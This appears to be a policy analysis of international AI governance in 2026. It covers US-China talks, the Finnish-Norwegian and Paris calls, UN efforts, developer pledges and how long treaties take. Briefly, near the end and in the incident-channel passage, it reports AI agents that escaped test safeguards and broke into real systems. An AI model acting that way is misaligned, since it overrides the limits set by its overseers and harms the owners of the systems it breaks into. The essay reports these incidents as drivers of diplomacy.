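American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

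It is unclear whether that meeting between officials happened. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told an American audience that the US government had begun "establishing a new dialogue with China". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. The two presidents discussed superintelligence at the summit, but press accounts do not mention a separate session between officials. The presidents' conversation may have replaced it.

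The incident channel is also less settled than Bessent made it sound. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two sides agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, but its scope and operation are still unclear. They would have to decide, for example, whether a company's agent that escapes a test without doing damage counts as an incident, and how soon a government has to report it.

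Bessent said after the summit that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In 2024 President Biden and Xi made a narrower promise, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise included a way to check compliance. Officials from the two countries held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but held no second round before Biden left office.

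The new talks have at least survived one dispute. Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times notes that China's account of the meeting mentioned AI safety but not the chip controls. The two governments can easily keep these subjects apart while the talks require no concessions from either side, but that would be impossible in a deal that offered China chips in return for restraint.

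Much also depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents no longer have to settle every dispute themselves. An incident channel with permanent staff would be a small step in that direction.

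### Two calls from the middle powers

The governments that have asked for an institution are mostly middle powers, countries with some diplomatic or economic weight but without a large share of frontier AI. On 21 September, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

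They call on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability. On the ladder of arrangements, such an institution would be close to the intergovernmental organisation with inspectors and well short of a federal body. They do not say what the states could decide at such a meeting, or by what majority.

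Leaders from 31 countries discussed the initiative online on 28 October. Experts from interested states will now look at possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Kazakhstan signed both the call and the WAICO agreement, so at least one government does not think it has to choose between them.

Macron's meeting on 9 November produced a second text, the Paris call. Nine governments signed it at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Two weeks later, 17 had signed. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of non-sensitive test results, and confidential channels for whistleblowers.

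The Paris call is weaker on institutions than the Finnish-Norwegian one, since its signatories promise only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the call has no timetable or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the text but expected it to fail without regulators to follow up. "It hasn't worked before," he said of voluntary standards in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*.

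Neither text is binding, as critics point out, but governments produced both within four months of the Hugging Face attack. They could not have agreed a treaty that quickly. Agreement on test methods and incident categories would also help any later inspectorate. A bigger weakness may be that the signatories want different things. Japan's prime minister stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, while Britain wants to advance international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China.

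### What the UN can offer

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and neither can give orders to governments. The panel's members serve as individuals and summarise the evidence. The Dialogue brings governments together once a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them, so the meeting did more to put frontier AI on the Council's agenda than to bring a limit on it closer.

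Two months later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with no negotiated outcome planned. The summit opened discussion of a framework that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed for managing AI risks. His envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that the framework was a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. At the summit Guterres called for independent oversight but assured governments that he did not want a single model for all of them (WAM (2026)).

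Many countries want help from the UN more than they want limits on American or Chinese companies. Gill says that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a fund to build expertise in poorer countries. Gill also argues that dangers can arise wherever somebody uses AI without adequate safeguards, not only in a few leading laboratories (Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). He is right, but addressing all of those dangers would require a very long agenda. One roundtable at Bridgetown was about access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. A ministry in a poor country may reasonably care more about these than about a cap on training that would never affect its own companies.

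### Developers and voters

OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. In November 2026 OpenAI signed the much milder Paris call, as did Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face and three smaller developers. The signatories promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting down their models, including during training, but each company would decide for itself when to use them. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition that a reluctant company could use to avoid it.

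Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, and the first list of signatories includes no Chinese developer. A company that takes the promises seriously therefore has no assurance that its main rivals will do the same. This gives the signatories a commercial reason to want binding rules for everyone, though they might be less keen once they saw how strict the rules were.

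Voters seem more willing than their governments to restrict AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a Future of Life Institute survey that year, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The Gallup result is better evidence because the institute campaigns for that view, but Gallup asked about a milder policy.

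People may support rules on AI without supporting an international body. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, while 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. A treaty that only the United States and China controlled would therefore start with little public trust in most of the world. None of these surveys asked whether people would let foreigners overrule their own government, and support for that would probably be lower.

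### Three ways to start

Governments could begin with a deal between the United States and China, a coalition of middle powers, or a negotiation open to every UN member. The shares of computing power in this table come from Epoch AI's 2025 study of large AI supercomputers, which put about 75 per cent of their capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These shares are rough because the study covered only perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world total and some Chinese sites are secret.

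| | US-China deal first | Middle powers first | Universal UN process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block it | Either government, and 34 US senators if it is a treaty | No outsider, though members can weaken the text | Any state if the talks run by consensus |
| Share of frontier compute | About 90% | About 10% at most | Nearly all if everyone joins, about 10% without the US and China |
| What would draw others in | Access to chips | Access to markets and to trusted tests | Funding, training and a seat at the table |
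| Most likely failure | It stops at a warning channel | It never reaches the leading developers | It produces a text too vague to restrain anyone |

A US-China deal is the only one of the three that would cover most frontier AI from the start. In the US, however, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can always block it. Trump could sign an executive agreement instead, but a later president could abandon it as easily as Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. China would know this and might hesitate to give up anything it could not quickly get back.

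The middle powers can start at any time, because neither great power has a vote. They hold a tenth of the world's computing power but have more influence than that share suggests, because the chip industry depends on equipment from the Netherlands, which signed both calls, and Japan, which signed the Paris one. However, a coalition would need Taiwan and South Korea before it could seriously threaten chip supplies, and neither was among the first signatories of either call.

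The coalition's members may also give way under American pressure. If Washington threatened to delay chip deliveries to Singapore or raise tariffs on Canadian cars, either country might soften a rule that American developers disliked. The coalition is more likely to survive if it starts with work that Washington has no strong reason to oppose, such as shared test methods and incident reports, although it would then take longer to begin restraining anyone.

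A UN process has the best claim to speak for everyone, and a single state cannot stop the General Assembly from acting, as the vote on the scientific panel showed. But the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, and a treaty it adopted would bind only the states that joined. The process would also leave out Taiwan, the main maker of advanced chips, because Taiwan is not a UN member and China would oppose giving it a seat.

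The three routes can also be combined. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT in August 1967. Other countries then won some changes, including a promise of disarmament talks, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968. An AI treaty could develop in a similar way, with the middle powers preparing inspection methods while the United States and China negotiated limits. But both would have to want a treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did by 1967. If they don't, the middle powers may be able to do no more than prepare for some time.

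### Chips and markets as inducements

The US government already decides which countries get advanced chips. On 16 November it announced a rule that requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centres.

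The same licences could reward countries for adopting safety rules, as Belfield suggests. They would reach countries in both camps, such as Singapore, which signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, and Indonesia, which joined WAICO. But a government that already has to satisfy Washington about its Chinese customers may see a further safety condition as another means of US control. The offer would be more attractive if a group of countries set the condition together and Washington agreed to be bound by it, which it has shown no sign of doing.

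China would need a much better offer than any now under discussion. Trump suggested in November that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. China is unlikely to accept inspections in exchange for chips that its rivals have already replaced. Current chips might interest it, but many in Washington regard them as America's main advantage.

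The middle powers' best offer is access to their markets. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia have more than a quarter of the world's GDP, so few AI companies would want to lose all of them. If all five required the same safety tests, a developer could pass once and sell in all five markets, so companies would have something to gain as well as something to lose. But the tests would not cover a model that a company never sold, and a company that expected superintelligence within a few years might choose to do without European customers for a while.

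### Treaties are slow

Six treaties that entered into force suggest how long an AI treaty might take. The last column shows how many times the length of task that AI models can complete would double in the same period. Researchers measure that length by how long the task would take a skilled person. Recent estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, put the doubling time at about four months.

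| Treaty | Starting point | Entry into force | Years | AI doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Canada's invitation, October 1996 | March 1999 | 2.4 | 7 |
| IAEA Statute | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3.6 | 11 |
| Montreal Protocol | Decision to negotiate, March 1985 | January 1989 | 3.8 | 11 |
| Paris Agreement | Decision to negotiate, December 2011 | November 2016 | 4.9 | 15 |
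| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland's first proposal, October 1958 | March 1970 | 11.4 | 34 |
| International Criminal Court | Trinidad and Tobago's proposal, August 1989 | July 2002 | 12.9 | 39 |

If the Finnish-Norwegian call was the starting point, an AI treaty that moved as fast as the landmine campaign would enter into force in February 2029, a month after Trump leaves office. If it took the median time of the six, a little over four years, it would enter into force in early 2031.

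Seven doublings multiply the length of the tasks models can do by 128. If models could do two days of a person's work when negotiations began, they could do about a year's work when the treaty took effect. After the 13 doublings of the median case, they could do more than sixty years' work. Nobody knows if the trend will last that long, and a longer task is not necessarily more dangerous. But a treaty that named particular models or tests would be out of date before it took effect.

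The table makes diplomacy look more successful than it is, because it leaves out treaties that never took effect, such as the comprehensive nuclear test ban. But it is too pessimistic about speed, because governments have quicker methods. They can apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as members of the GATT, the main agreement on world trade, did from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Two governments can also make an agreement that does not need their parliaments' approval. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline through a memorandum that took effect the day they signed it in June 1963.

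That favours a short first agreement between the United States and China, with numbers that a joint committee can change later. But the quick methods have worked best for modest commitments. A hotline does not remove any weapons, and governments that applied the GATT provisionally could leave at sixty days' notice.

### Does it take a disaster?

Many people doubt that the great powers will accept limits before AI causes a disaster. The incidents of 2026 are a partial test of this view, because they were alarming but killed nobody.

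Incidents in which AI systems got round test safeguards and broke into real systems clearly changed the diplomacy. The Finnish-Norwegian call cites them, and Gill gives them as the reason for the Bridgetown summit. He says 135 countries mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 a year earlier. The incidents may also have helped bring about the US-China channel, which is designed for such events, although the two governments were already improving relations for other reasons.

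They produced no limits. Kratsios's position on global governance did not change between February and September, and Trump was still ruling out strong regulation in November. So the claim is wrong about small steps such as warnings and shared tests, but nothing in 2026 refutes it for a cap on training.

Nuclear power followed a similar pattern after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. By September, states had agreed on a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents, and it took effect in October. A convention on reactor safety took until 1996, and it relies on governments reporting on their own reactors and reviewing one another's reports. The first convention was quick partly because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on early warning the year before. This is a good argument for the middle powers' work on standards, even if the great powers ignore it for now,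 because governments would probably use whatever text was ready after a disaster.

But even a disaster might not persuade governments to accept such a body. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet the World Health Organization's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they still had to negotiate an important annex. By then the United States had announced that it was leaving the organisation.

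Whether a disaster led to an agreement would depend largely on whom governments blamed. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, many Americans would conclude that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and a race would become more likely. The 2026 incidents were easier to discuss calmly because the agents and one of their main victims were American. A disaster would be most likely to lead to an agreement if each government believed it could just as easily have started in one of its own laboratories.
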